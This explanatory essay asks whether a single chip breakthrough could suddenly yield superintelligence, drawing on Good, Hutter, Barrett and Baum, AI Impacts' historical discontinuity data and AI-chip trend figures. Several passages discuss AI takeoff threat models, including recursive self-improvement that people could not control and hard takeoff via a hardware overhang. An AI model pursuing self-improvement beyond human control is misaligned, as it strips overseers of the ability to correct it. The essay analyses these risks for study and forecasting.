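# The "God chip": could one hardware breakthrough produce superintelligence, suddenly or by accident?

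## What the idea of a "God chip" claims

A "God chip" is an informal name for a hypothetical computer chip so much better than its predecessors that it leads to superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all intellectual domains. In the usual picture, a company makes the chip, somebody runs AI software on it, and superintelligence arrives in one step, perhaps before anyone intended it or noticed. Web and news searches found no documented use of the phrase in this sense. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, did speak of "God AI" in the *No Priors* episode *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Reasoning Models* (2026), but he meant a model with supreme command of everything from human language to proteins and physics, not a chip. He added that it "just doesn't exist", as Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth* reports.

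### What an AI chip does

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers and a procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Nearly all of this computation is multiplication and addition, and most of it can be done in parallel because one multiplication rarely depends on the result of another. An accelerator, such as a graphics processor (GPU), is a chip designed for this arithmetic. It has thousands of simple units that multiply and add simultaneously, while an ordinary processor has a modest number of versatile cores.

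Engineers count the arithmetic in FLOP, single operations on numbers with a fractional part, and they give a chip's speed in FLOP/s, operations per second. The total amount of calculation that goes into a job is its compute. If n chips work for t seconds at a useful speed of s FLOP/s each, the compute is

C = n × s × t.

Using a better chip raises s, using more chips raises n, and running them for longer raises t. For many purposes, it makes little difference which of them increases.

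Developers use compute for training and inference. In training, the developer runs batches of examples through the model and slightly adjusts the numbers inside it after each batch, often for weeks and on thousands of chips. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or work through a task. A God chip could let developers train a larger model or give a model more practice than was previously feasible. It could also let them run an existing model faster, run more copies of it, or have it work longer on each problem.

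A high FLOP/s figure can be misleading, because a chip's speed also depends on its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read the numbers it multiplies. For example, a model might have 100 billion numbers, one byte each, and run on a chip that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and reads 5 × 10¹² bytes per second (round figures, for illustration). To produce the next fragment of a word for one user, the chip has to read all 100 billion bytes, which takes 20 milliseconds. The arithmetic, one multiplication and one addition per number, takes 0.2 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore idle about 99 percent of the time, and if they were a hundred times faster but the memory stayed the same, that user would get text almost no faster. Operators reduce the problem by serving many users with each pass through the memory, but they do not eliminate it.

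Energy per operation matters just as much, so a God chip would have to be far more energy-efficient as well as far faster. A chip that uses one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) per operation and performs 10¹⁵ operations per second draws 1,000 watts, about as much as a small electric heater. A chip a thousand times faster at the same energy per operation would draw a megawatt. Nobody could supply that much power to a piece of silicon that fits in the hand, or remove the heat it would produce.

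### The argument and its four claims

The strongest version of the argument starts with the observation that for years developers have made their models more capable by using more compute on broadly similar methods. Each generation of accelerators increases the available compute by a moderate factor, and everyone plans for that pattern to continue, but nothing guarantees that it will. Someone may find a device that does a thousand times more arithmetic per joule, has memory to match, and can be made in existing factories. A laboratory that ran its ordinary training procedure on such chips would make, in one run, the progress that others had expected to take a decade or two. It would need no new theory of intelligence, and its staff might have intended only to make a cheaper version of last year's model.

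That argument contains four separate claims:

- A chip can leap far above the trend of its predecessors.
- Enough copies of it can exist soon.
- Compute is what superintelligence still lacks.
- The step could be quick, or could happen without anyone intending it.

Any of these claims can be false while the other three are true. The claim of a leap fails if the new device does arithmetic quickly but can't get data fast enough, as in the example above. The claim about copies can fail even if each chip is far faster than existing ones. Suppose a company already runs 100,000 ordinary accelerators and receives ten prototypes, each a thousand times as fast. By the formula for compute, the ten prototypes equal 10,000 ordinary chips, a tenth of what the company already had. It would need a hundred prototypes to double its compute. The claim about what is missing fails if the obstacle is software,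 data or the time laboratory experiments take, because a faster chip would not remove it. The claim that the step is sudden or accidental fails if engineers plan it and watch it happen over years.

The full story requires all four claims to be true, so their probabilities multiply. If each claim has a 50% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the full story has a one in sixteen chance. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the true figures could be well above or below 50%, but the multiplication is a reason for caution about any story that depends on this many claims. A weaker version of the story drops the claim that the breakthrough leads to superintelligence suddenly or by accident. In that version, people use a very good chip to build superintelligence slowly and on purpose, which is a much less strange forecast.

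### Leaps, fast progress and accidents

People who discuss the subject often run together three things: a discontinuity, progress that is merely fast, and an accident.

A discontinuity is an advance well above the past trend, and its size is the number of years the old trend would have taken to reach the same level. If chip speed doubles every two years, a thousandfold improvement takes about ten doublings, so a chip that brought it all at once would be a discontinuity of roughly twenty years. A chip that doubles its predecessor's speed two years later is not a discontinuity, because it only keeps up with the trend.

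Progress can be very fast and still continuous. If the doubling time fell to three months, the same thousandfold improvement would take two and a half years. Institutions might struggle badly to keep up, but a forecaster could still predict each step by extending the trend from the previous quarter's figures. A discontinuity is a jump that this method would not predict.

Whether something is an accident depends on what people intended and foresaw, and has little to do with how fast it happens. A developer making steady progress can cross an important threshold without knowing where it was, while a laboratory can plan a large advance for years and announce the date.

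In an interview with Colossus (2023), Gavin Uberti, the founder of an AI-chip company, said he did not believe that machines would be as smart as people one day and a hundred times smarter the next, because each step from GPT to GPT-3 to GPT-4, language models from OpenAI, had required exponentially more compute. This is a good argument against a sudden jump on ordinary hardware, but a weaker one against the God chip, which by definition supplies exponentially more compute all at once. It still implies a limit on how far the chip could advance AI. If each generation of models needs, say, thirty times the compute of the last, a thousandfold gain is enough for two more generations. The chip's properties do not determine whether those models would be superintelligent.

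### Where the parts of the idea come from

The oldest part of the idea is a feedback loop. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He called the machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* includes this condition when it quotes the passage. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century.

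Good guessed that computers would attain perhaps a millionfold advantage over the brain in pulse rate, and that an ultraintelligent machine would still need to be "ultraparallel", doing a great many things at once (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). Modern accelerators fit that description fairly well. But Good did not think hardware would be enough. He wrote that designing the machine requires understanding more about the human brain, human thought, or both. His loop also starts only once an ultraintelligent machine exists, whereas the God chip is a proposal for how to get the first one.

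*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) describes the belief that hardware is the main thing to wait for. Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, traced the optimism of the time to the belief that in 20 to 30 years a single computer would match the raw computing power of a human brain and that software would not lag far behind. He put the brain's capacity at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Several rough methods agree on this range: counting neurons and synapses, scaling up simulations of tiny parts of the brain, and comparing speech-recognition programs with the auditory cortex. The forecast rested on Moore's law, which Hutter stated as computing power doubling every year and a half. At that rate, computing power would double 13 to 20 times in 20 to 30 years, increasing by a factor of between ten thousand and a million.

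So in the view that Hutter summarized, the hardware arrives on trend, without a leap, and a God chip would only bring it sooner. The weak point is the belief about software, which he reported without defending it at length. A single accelerator of the mid-2020s already performs around 10¹⁵ operations per second at the reduced precision that neural networks tolerate, but having one is not enough to produce a superintelligence. The estimates of the brain's computing power may be too low, or the software may have lagged.

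Hutter also separated a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level. He quoted an argument for a speed explosion by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research work, and AIs do the research. The first doubling takes two years, but the AIs then work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, after which speed would be infinite. Hutter expected the laws of physics to prevent literally infinite speed, but he thought computers were still so far from the limits that the change could be vast anyway. He also asked what such an explosion would feel like to the minds inside it, since they may notice nothing if everything around them speeds up uniformly. A chip by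 itself supplies speed, so the case for a God chip also has to show that speed turns into intelligence.

In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, the risk analysts Barrett and Baum (2016) mapped the possibilities with a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace how failures combine to cause, for example, a nuclear accident. The tree begins when people create a "seed AI", which can improve its own hardware or software. The AI then improves itself repeatedly until it becomes superintelligent, a transition called takeoff. A takeoff is "hard" if it happens too quickly for people to intervene, and "soft" if they have time. Barrett and Baum listed three routes to a hard takeoff: the AI may find abundant hardware already in place (a "hardware overhang"), rapidly develop faster hardware, or rapidly develop smarter software. Each route also has a gradual version that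 leads to a soft takeoff.

The God chip resembles the faster-hardware route, but the order of events differs. On that route, an AI that can already design better chips develops the hardware. In the popular picture, people make the chip and machine intelligence comes afterwards. A chip designed by people would enter the tree at other points. It could help people create the seed AI, most directly through whole brain emulation, the simulation of a scanned human brain. Emulation relies more on technical capability and less on theoretical insight than the alternatives do, though somebody would still have to scan the brain. Or the chip could fill the world's data centers before any seed AI exists, which would prepare the abundant-hardware route.

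Barrett and Baum repeated a suggestion from earlier writers that a seed AI that arrives early will run on slower machines, making a soft takeoff more likely. By the same reasoning, a great leap in chips just before the seed AI arrives would make a hard takeoff more likely. This seems the most defensible version of the God chip idea, in which the chip multiplies the effect of an AI that people have very nearly finished by other means, rather than creating one. Barrett and Baum doubted that a seed AI would appear by accident, writing that it is "presumably not going to spontaneously materialize out of thin air", but they kept a branch of the tree for networks of AIs, including the old notion of an internet that wakes up. The tree gives the conditions for each outcome but no probabilities, because they considered the quantities too uncertain.

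### What people who expect superintelligence soon point to

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving". According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *'Superintelligence is arriving'*, he based this on AI models, which he expected to be intelligent enough to "automate all of AI research". He also found it hard to imagine that people could keep control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. This is Good's loop again, and it is closest to the software route on Barrett and Baum's map. In the longer extracts printed in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, the remaining gaps were "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation", with no mention of a better chip among them.

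Wang's post is evidence of what a well-placed insider believes, but it doesn't establish that he is right. He was responding to a claim by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with the company's Claude model. Mathematicians had not yet checked the proof when Lichtenberg wrote. Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived'* reports that Musk posted the same day that superintelligence "has arrived", while the cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted by Common Dreams, saw no risk that it was coming at all. Wang himself described a series of rapid steps rather than a single leap. According to Mint, he likened the proof to the result of OpenAI's o3 model on a mathematics competition in December 2024, and said the two years since had brought progress on limitations other than raw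 reasoning.

Hardware is still part of the discussion. Lichtenberg reports that Meta expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, largely because of AI infrastructure. Wang also cited approvingly a proposal by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that AI companies devote most of their compute to customers rather than to self-improving AI. The proposal makes sense only if the amount of compute affects how fast AI can improve itself. But it concerns how companies divide the chips they have, and it would apply just as well if chip performance never jumped above its trend.

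## How often a technology jumps ahead of its trend

The God chip story starts with a chip that leaps far above the trend of its predecessors. The record of other technologies gives some idea of how often such leaps happen. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, studied this question for several years to get a baseline for how likely AI is to advance in a sudden jump. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 21 areas of technology, from pyramids to particle accelerators.

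### How AI Impacts counted jumps

The researchers began with about ninety suggestions for technologies that might have jumped. Friends and readers sent some of them, and the researchers found others by searching online for images of graphs with an abrupt step. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reports that they also offered between $50 and $500 for a strong historical example.

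Measuring progress in a technology such as the cotton gin requires choosing a metric. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists several for the gin, including the cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, and the number of injuries. The researchers preferred metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which they could find data. They left out metrics too unrelated to anything people care about for a jump to matter, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

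They then went through each series of records point by point. At each point they estimated the past rate of progress, usually as a straight line or an exponential, converted the new advance into years at that rate, and subtracted the years that had actually passed. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year, and a new device reaches 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years of progress and took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For a trend that doubles every T years, the same calculation is

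D = T × log₂(new value / old value) − years elapsed.

Because the measure subtracts elapsed time, a technology that stands still for a century and then makes a century's worth of progress at once does not count as a jump. AI Impacts classed discontinuities of ten to a hundred years as moderate and those of a hundred years or more as large.

Some of the calculated jumps are probably not real. Cotton gins of 1747 and 1788 each appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of their trend, most likely because the researchers had few records of earlier gins. A researcher therefore made a subjective judgment about whether each jump was a clear departure from a well-established trend, and the group called those that passed "robust". Argon flashes, an intense light source of the 1940s, came out about a thousand years ahead of the trend in artificial light, but the jump was not judged robust.

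In the 38 trends that the group examined, it found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more, 39 of them over a century. One event can produce jumps in several trends, and the 88 discontinuities came from 63 events. Only ten events produced a jump that was both robust and longer than a century. Katja Grace, one of the project's main authors, described these ten in an update on the findings, Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*. (The update gives the number of trends as 37 at the start and 38 at the end.) In order of date, they are:

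| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
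| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBCO, a ceramic superconductor | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

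About a third of the trends, 12 of the 38, had at least one large, robust jump. Because some of the trends cover very long periods, the average rate was only 0.001 such jumps per year, or about a one percent chance per decade for each trend. The rate for a modern technology may be higher, since the average includes many centuries in which little happened, and most of the discontinuities date from after 1800. But Grace found no obvious rise in the rate since 1800, and seven of the nine robust events since 1900 had happened by 1960.

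### The largest jump: explosives in 1945

Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a technology jumping ahead of its trend. Engineers rate an explosive by its relative effectiveness, which is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from a rating of about 0.5 to about 2, doubling once every 500 years. The bombs of 1945 had a rating of about 4,500, which is 2,250 times the previous best, or about 11 more doublings. At the earlier rate, that increase would have taken about 5,600 years.

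AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the bomb about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend, using the group's own data points. Fitting a straight line instead of an exponential, or leaving out early gunpowder, still gives a jump of over 3,000 years. If anything, these figures understate the jump, because the bomb's rating counts the weight of the whole weapon, while the ratings of chemical explosives count only the explosive.

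The result is very different when measured by cost. AI Impacts estimated that, in 2014 dollars, one more bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace. The average over the first nine bombs, including factories and research, was about $111,000 per ton. TNT itself had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, and ammonium nitrate about $5,600 for the same explosive energy. These figures are rough, and those for conventional explosives leave out the bomb casing and other parts around the explosive, but they give no sign that the first nuclear weapons were cheaper. The cost later fell to an estimated $400 or so per ton for a batch of weapons that the United States was planning in 2013.

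So nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend by weight, but perhaps not ahead at all by cost. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, suggested that one reason is that people look hardest for improvements in the things they care about most, so those measures will rise smoothly if there are plenty of small improvements to find. She also noted that the cost of an attack may have dropped more abruptly than the cost of the explosive, because a single plane could deliver a nuclear weapon, while the same explosive power in ordinary bombs needed a great many planes and crews.

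This matters for the God chip because progress in chips can also be measured in several ways. A device could be a thousand times faster than an ordinary accelerator and cost a thousand times as much. Speed per chip would jump, but a laboratory with a fixed budget could buy no more compute than before.

### What caused the jumps

Nuclear weapons jumped ahead of their trend mainly because no material stores an amount of energy between that of chemical fuels and nuclear ones. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) compares the energy stored in a kilogram of various materials. In its table, the most energetic chemical fuel is hydrogen, at 142 megajoules, and the least energetic nuclear one is tritium, at about 584,000. Moving from chemical to nuclear energy therefore meant increasing the energy per kilogram several thousand times.

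Grace noted that a gap of this kind does not by itself produce a jump. Jet engines can push a car much faster than piston engines can, but the first jet cars to take the land speed record beat it only narrowly. The record then rose by about 164 miles per hour each year, up from about 1.8 before. Engineers could build a poor jet car first and improve it, but Grace argued that a poor nuclear bomb was hardly an option, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material.

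A reader objected in the comments that nuclear weapons can be very small, such as the American Davy Crockett, with a yield of about 10 tons of TNT. Another reader replied that, for its weight, the Davy Crockett was much closer to other nuclear weapons, and that the important question was whether a weak bomb would have been easier to build in 1945. AI Impacts' later page on explosives puts less weight on the chain reaction and attributes the jump mostly to the energy gap.

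The superconductor also came with a revision of basic physics. A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance, but only below a certain temperature. In 1911 physicists found the first one, mercury, which superconducts below 4.2 kelvin, about four degrees above absolute zero. The record rose slowly for decades, and physicists took the standard theory of 1957 to rule out anything above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit. A year later YBCO, a related ceramic, superconducted at over 90 kelvin. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* (2020) gives the earlier rate of progress as 0.41 kelvin a year and the size of the jump as 140 years of progress at that rate. Afterwards the record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year.

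The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was a jump with a different cause. Passenger ships had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years when John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in a modified bomber in 1919, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Planes had been getting faster every year, but this didn't affect the Atlantic record until they had the range to cross. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could already fly at about 30 miles per hour, an average speed that liners reached in about 1909. If it had been able to fly the 1,600 miles, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a jump.

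The intercontinental ballistic missile is an even clearer case. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so like a thrown stone it must start fast to go far. By Grace's estimate, a missile needs about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at its narrowest. The fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' payload series before the missile, a Lockheed Constellation of 1945, reached 288 knots. The first missile with enough range was therefore bound to break the speed record by a huge margin, as the Soviet R-7 did in 1957. Grace observed that someone watching the trends could have predicted this. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and the speed a rocket needed to cross an ocean could be calculated with simple physics.

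The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, yet it needed neither new physics nor a threshold. As far as Grace could tell, it existed because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it would be a good idea. Its owners never filled the holds, and after years of losses they sold it to a company that used it to lay telegraph cable. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for forty years. The Paris Gun of the First World War may be similar. It fired shells about 25 miles up, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was inaccurate, its shells carried little explosive, and it wore out its barrels quickly. The German army wanted to frighten Parisians, and Grace suggested that such a gun might have been feasible for some time without being worth the trouble.

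### Which of these causes a chip could share

A chip could repeat the nuclear case only if a physical effect made each operation thousands of times cheaper and something prevented anyone from building a poor version first. The second condition is hard to meet because engineers can usually build one new switch in a laboratory, then a small circuit, then a slow chip, and each step gives competitors and forecasters some warning. The superconductor shows that a single property of a material can jump within a year. But that jump was in the temperature at which the ceramic superconducts, not in the performance of any product, and turning a better material into a working processor takes much more work.

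A threshold seems the more likely cause. A new kind of processor might get faster every year but make too many errors to run a neural network, so it would not appear on any graph of AI accelerators. If its designers then reduced the error rate enough, it might enter the graph well above everything else. The jump would astonish people who followed only accelerators. A discontinuity could happen this way, but it fits badly with the part of the story in which nobody sees the chip coming, because people who had followed the new processor would not be surprised.

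A single determined builder could also produce a jump, although mostly in size. AI Impacts found more than five discontinuities per trend in measures of object size, compared with an average of about two. A rich company could build a chip, or more plausibly a whole computer, several times larger than anyone else considers sensible. This would raise the record for the largest machine without making computation cheaper, and the machine might fail commercially, as the steamship *Great Eastern* did.

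Jumps were also more common in product features, such as a ship's size, than in measures closer to the purpose of the activity, such as the cotton a worker can gin in a day. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 discontinuities in each of the 16 product features and 0.7 in each of the other 22 metrics. A chip's peak FLOP/s is a product feature, while the cost of training a given model is much closer to what buyers want. If the pattern holds for chips, an announced leap in peak speed should be less surprising than a leap in what a laboratory can train on a given budget.

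The first transatlantic telegraph is a good example of the difference. It was about two thousand years ahead of the trend for sending a 140-character message, because the alternative was a ship that took over a week. But the telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by sea.

### Has computing hardware ever jumped?

Computing hardware is not one of AI Impacts' 21 cases. The group's several pages on the price and performance of computers report growth rates but do not calculate any jump in years. Its *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reports that the computing power a dollar buys has grown tenfold about every five years since the 1940s when measured in millions of instructions per second, and about every 7.7 years when measured in FLOP/s. In that time engineers replaced vacuum tubes with transistors and put the transistors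 on integrated circuits, and neither change left an obvious step in the long-run trend.

The growth rate has varied a good deal, however. AI Impacts cites estimates by the economist William Nordhaus of less than 30 percent a year in the 1960s and 1970s and around 80 percent a year in the 1980s and 1990s. Its *Recent trend in the cost of computing* found slower progress in the years up to 2017, when the best graphics processors took 10 to 16 years to improve tenfold in price-performance.

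The growth rate of computing changed most in about 1940, with the move to electronic machines. Before then, one series shows a tenfold gain every twenty years and Nordhaus's shows a slight decline. Grace noticed that sharp changes in growth rate tend to coincide with jumps. Of the 15 trends that had such a change, 14 had at least one that coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it is right, the 1940s are the obvious place to look for a jump in computing, but AI Impacts did not measure one.

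The data may also be too rough to show a moderate jump. At a tenfold gain every 7.7 years, a machine would have to be about 20 times better than the last record to be ten years ahead. AI Impacts judged that figures that might be wrong by a factor of ten were good enough for the long-run trend, but errors that large would make a twentyfold jump hard to confirm. Grace (2017) also noted that records of past computing prices seem to disagree with one another.

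Among the 21 cases, the technologies most similar to computing hardware progressed smoothly. AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more ahead of the trend in how much data people could send and how far from 1840 to 2015, although the technology changed from telegraph wires to optical fiber. It also found none in the rating of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the current period of AI, was only a few years ahead of a trend that covered a short period.

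There is no known case of computing hardware making a jump comparable to the ten in the table. But nobody in this project ran the same calculation on computing hardware, so one could have been missed.

### Objections to the method

AI Impacts acknowledges that it looked for jumps where it expected to find them, so its figures don't measure how often technologies jump in general. The researchers treat the figures as a loose upper bound, since an arbitrary trend should jump less often than one that somebody nominated for jumping. If anything, this makes the God chip less likely. But the researchers followed some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps outside it, and they had yet to fully investigate about fifty of the suggestions.

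Another problem is that the size of a jump depends on which curve the researcher extends. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of Royal Navy warships, which AI Impacts used as a stand-in for large ships, followed something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply toward a particular date. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

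For chips, the size of a jump also depends on which trend it is measured against. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) estimated that the price of a given amount of graphics-processor speed was falling tenfold in about 17 years for single-precision arithmetic, but in about 5 years for a combined multiply-and-add at half precision. A chip that was a thousand times cheaper per operation would be about 51 years ahead on the first measure and 15 on the second. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* found a tenfold improvement in about 8 years across its whole dataset, which would put the same chip about 25 years ahead. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* fits a curve whose growth rate keeps rising, with a current doubling time of about 0.93 years. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement, or about ten doublings, takes a little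 over nine years, and the chip would not count as a discontinuity.

Counting in years also makes it much harder for a fast-moving technology to register a large jump. When explosives doubled in effectiveness every 500 years, a new one only had to be about 15 percent better than the last to be a century ahead. Computing has improved tenfold every 7.7 years, so a century of progress is a factor of about ten trillion. Even a chip a thousand times better than anything before it would be only about 23 years ahead, a moderate jump by AI Impacts' definition. Robust jumps of any size above ten years are therefore a better standard for a God chip than the ten great events, but these were rare as well. The researchers counted 20 in the 38 trends, 14 of them over a century.

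Some critics in online discussions of this research reject the whole approach. They argue that a writer can make almost any history look smooth or abrupt by choosing the metric, period and scale, and that the chosen period tends to fit the story the writer already believes. Their favorite example is explosive power per dollar, which makes the atomic bomb look ordinary. They argue that a physicist in the 1930s would have learned nothing useful from a graph of explosives but a great deal from measurements of atomic masses, which show how much energy fission can release.

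Part of this criticism is unfair to AI Impacts. The group applied fixed thresholds of ten and a hundred years, published its calculations, and counted the bomb as the largest jump on its list. It did not claim that technology must progress smoothly. Grace wrote that the results made her think jumps were more common than she had believed. She expected many small errors in the data but said she would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the robust events.

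The critics' point about physics is harder to answer, and Grace's explanations partly support it. The bomb and the missile were predictable because people knew the mechanism behind each, which was the energy in a nucleus for the bomb and the speed of a thrown object for the missile. The historical rate is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else about a technology, but engineers know a good deal about chips, including how much energy each operation uses now and the minimum that physics allows.

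## How fast AI chips improve and how much room physics leaves

The speed, price and efficiency of chips improve every year, but at different rates. The fullest public record of these rates is *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). It covers about 500 large AI machines that started up between 2019 and early 2025, and fits trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest at the time.

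The speed of these leading machines grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, doubling every nine months. The speed of each chip and the number of chips per machine both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. In January 2019, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had the most chips of any leading machine, with 27,648. By March 2025, Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000. It had cost about $7 billion and needed about 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 American households.

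Energy efficiency improved much more slowly, by a factor of 1.34 a year. If each chip's speed grows by a factor of 1.6 a year and its computation per watt by only 1.34, each chip must draw about a fifth more power every year. Some of the growth in speed per chip therefore came from supplying more electricity and removing more heat.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The statistical margins are fairly narrow (1.5 to 1.7 for speed per chip, 1.25 to 1.43 for efficiency), but they don't account for bias in which machines became publicly known.

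### The trends in 2026

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the same factor of 1.6 a year for speed per chip since 2015. Chips in general have improved more slowly than those in the leading machines. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (2024) gives a factor of 1.36 a year at a fixed precision of 16 bits per number. Pilz and colleagues report a similar factor of 1.38 and think the leading machines did better mainly because their owners buy the best chips.

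The price-performance of AI chips has recently been improving faster. Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 the speed a dollar buys has grown 49 percent a year after inflation, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. Since the early 2010s, it has grown 32 percent a year, doubling about every two and a half years.

Even ordinary progress comes in steps. Price-performance rose only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips. The GB300, a Blackwell chip, offers about 2.3 times the speed per dollar of the H100, the main chip of the previous generation. A hundredfold gain would take between five and six such steps.

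Chip prices differ because of profit margins as well as engineering. In the same data, Google's TPU v6e gives almost six times as much speed per dollar as the H100. But Epoch AI prices Google's chip at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and Nvidia's at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit. If a supplier gave up a large profit margin, its chips' price-performance would jump without any technical advance.

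The energy efficiency of leading AI chips probably improves by 30 to 40 percent a year, though the published figures don't quite agree. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) reports a doubling every two years. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips repeats the 40 percent but gives the doubling time as 2.7 years, which would be 29 percent a year. It also reports that Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, or 32 percent more each year. Pilz and colleagues found a rate of 34 percent for whole machines.

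Computing capacity at the largest sites has grown much faster than the performance of individual chips. Epoch AI finds that the record for capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus held the record in September 2024 with the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips. Its successor, Colossus 2, now has the equivalent of 1.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The total capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly, at about 2.5 times a year, down from about six times in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

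Training compute has grown fastest of all. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold. The total increase is about ten-thousandfold, so AI developers have multiplied their training compute by a hundred twice, and no single chip was responsible either time.

### Where the speed of each chip came from

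Engineers have made chips faster by fitting more transistors on them, specializing their circuits, using numbers with fewer bits, and packaging more silicon and memory together. Some of these improvements are easier to repeat than others.

The H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimeters of silicon. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calculates that each transistor takes up a square about 100 nanometers on a side. The paper cites an industry roadmap in which the spacing between transistor gates shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometers by 2037. If transistors shrank by that proportion in both length and width, 1.6 times as many would fit in the same area. Speed per chip has recently grown by that factor every year. The paper describes the roadmap as pessimistic, because physics permits much smaller transistors, but the roadmap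 does show what manufacturers expected.

Specialization has made AI chips much faster. An ordinary arithmetic unit needs an instruction for each operation or small group of operations. A matrix unit, which Nvidia calls a tensor core, multiplies two whole blocks of numbers with one instruction. It uses less of its circuitry for control and uses each fetched number several times. According to Adrian (2025), in *Latest Trends in Machine Learning Hardware Performance*, a summary of an earlier Epoch AI study, 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores is about ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

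Designers can't make that switch twice, but they could specialize further. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. They guess that at least a third of these, or about 49,000, serve 16-bit arithmetic. A bare multiplier for 16-bit numbers needs only about 4,800. A designer who removed everything but the multipliers might therefore gain about another factor of ten, but the chip would hardly be usable without circuitry to control them.

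Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, which take up less memory and need simpler circuits. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed. Neural networks tolerate the loss of precision well, and the common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. That is up to three halvings, or roughly an eightfold speedup. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower, and even one-bit numbers would be only two halvings below four bits.

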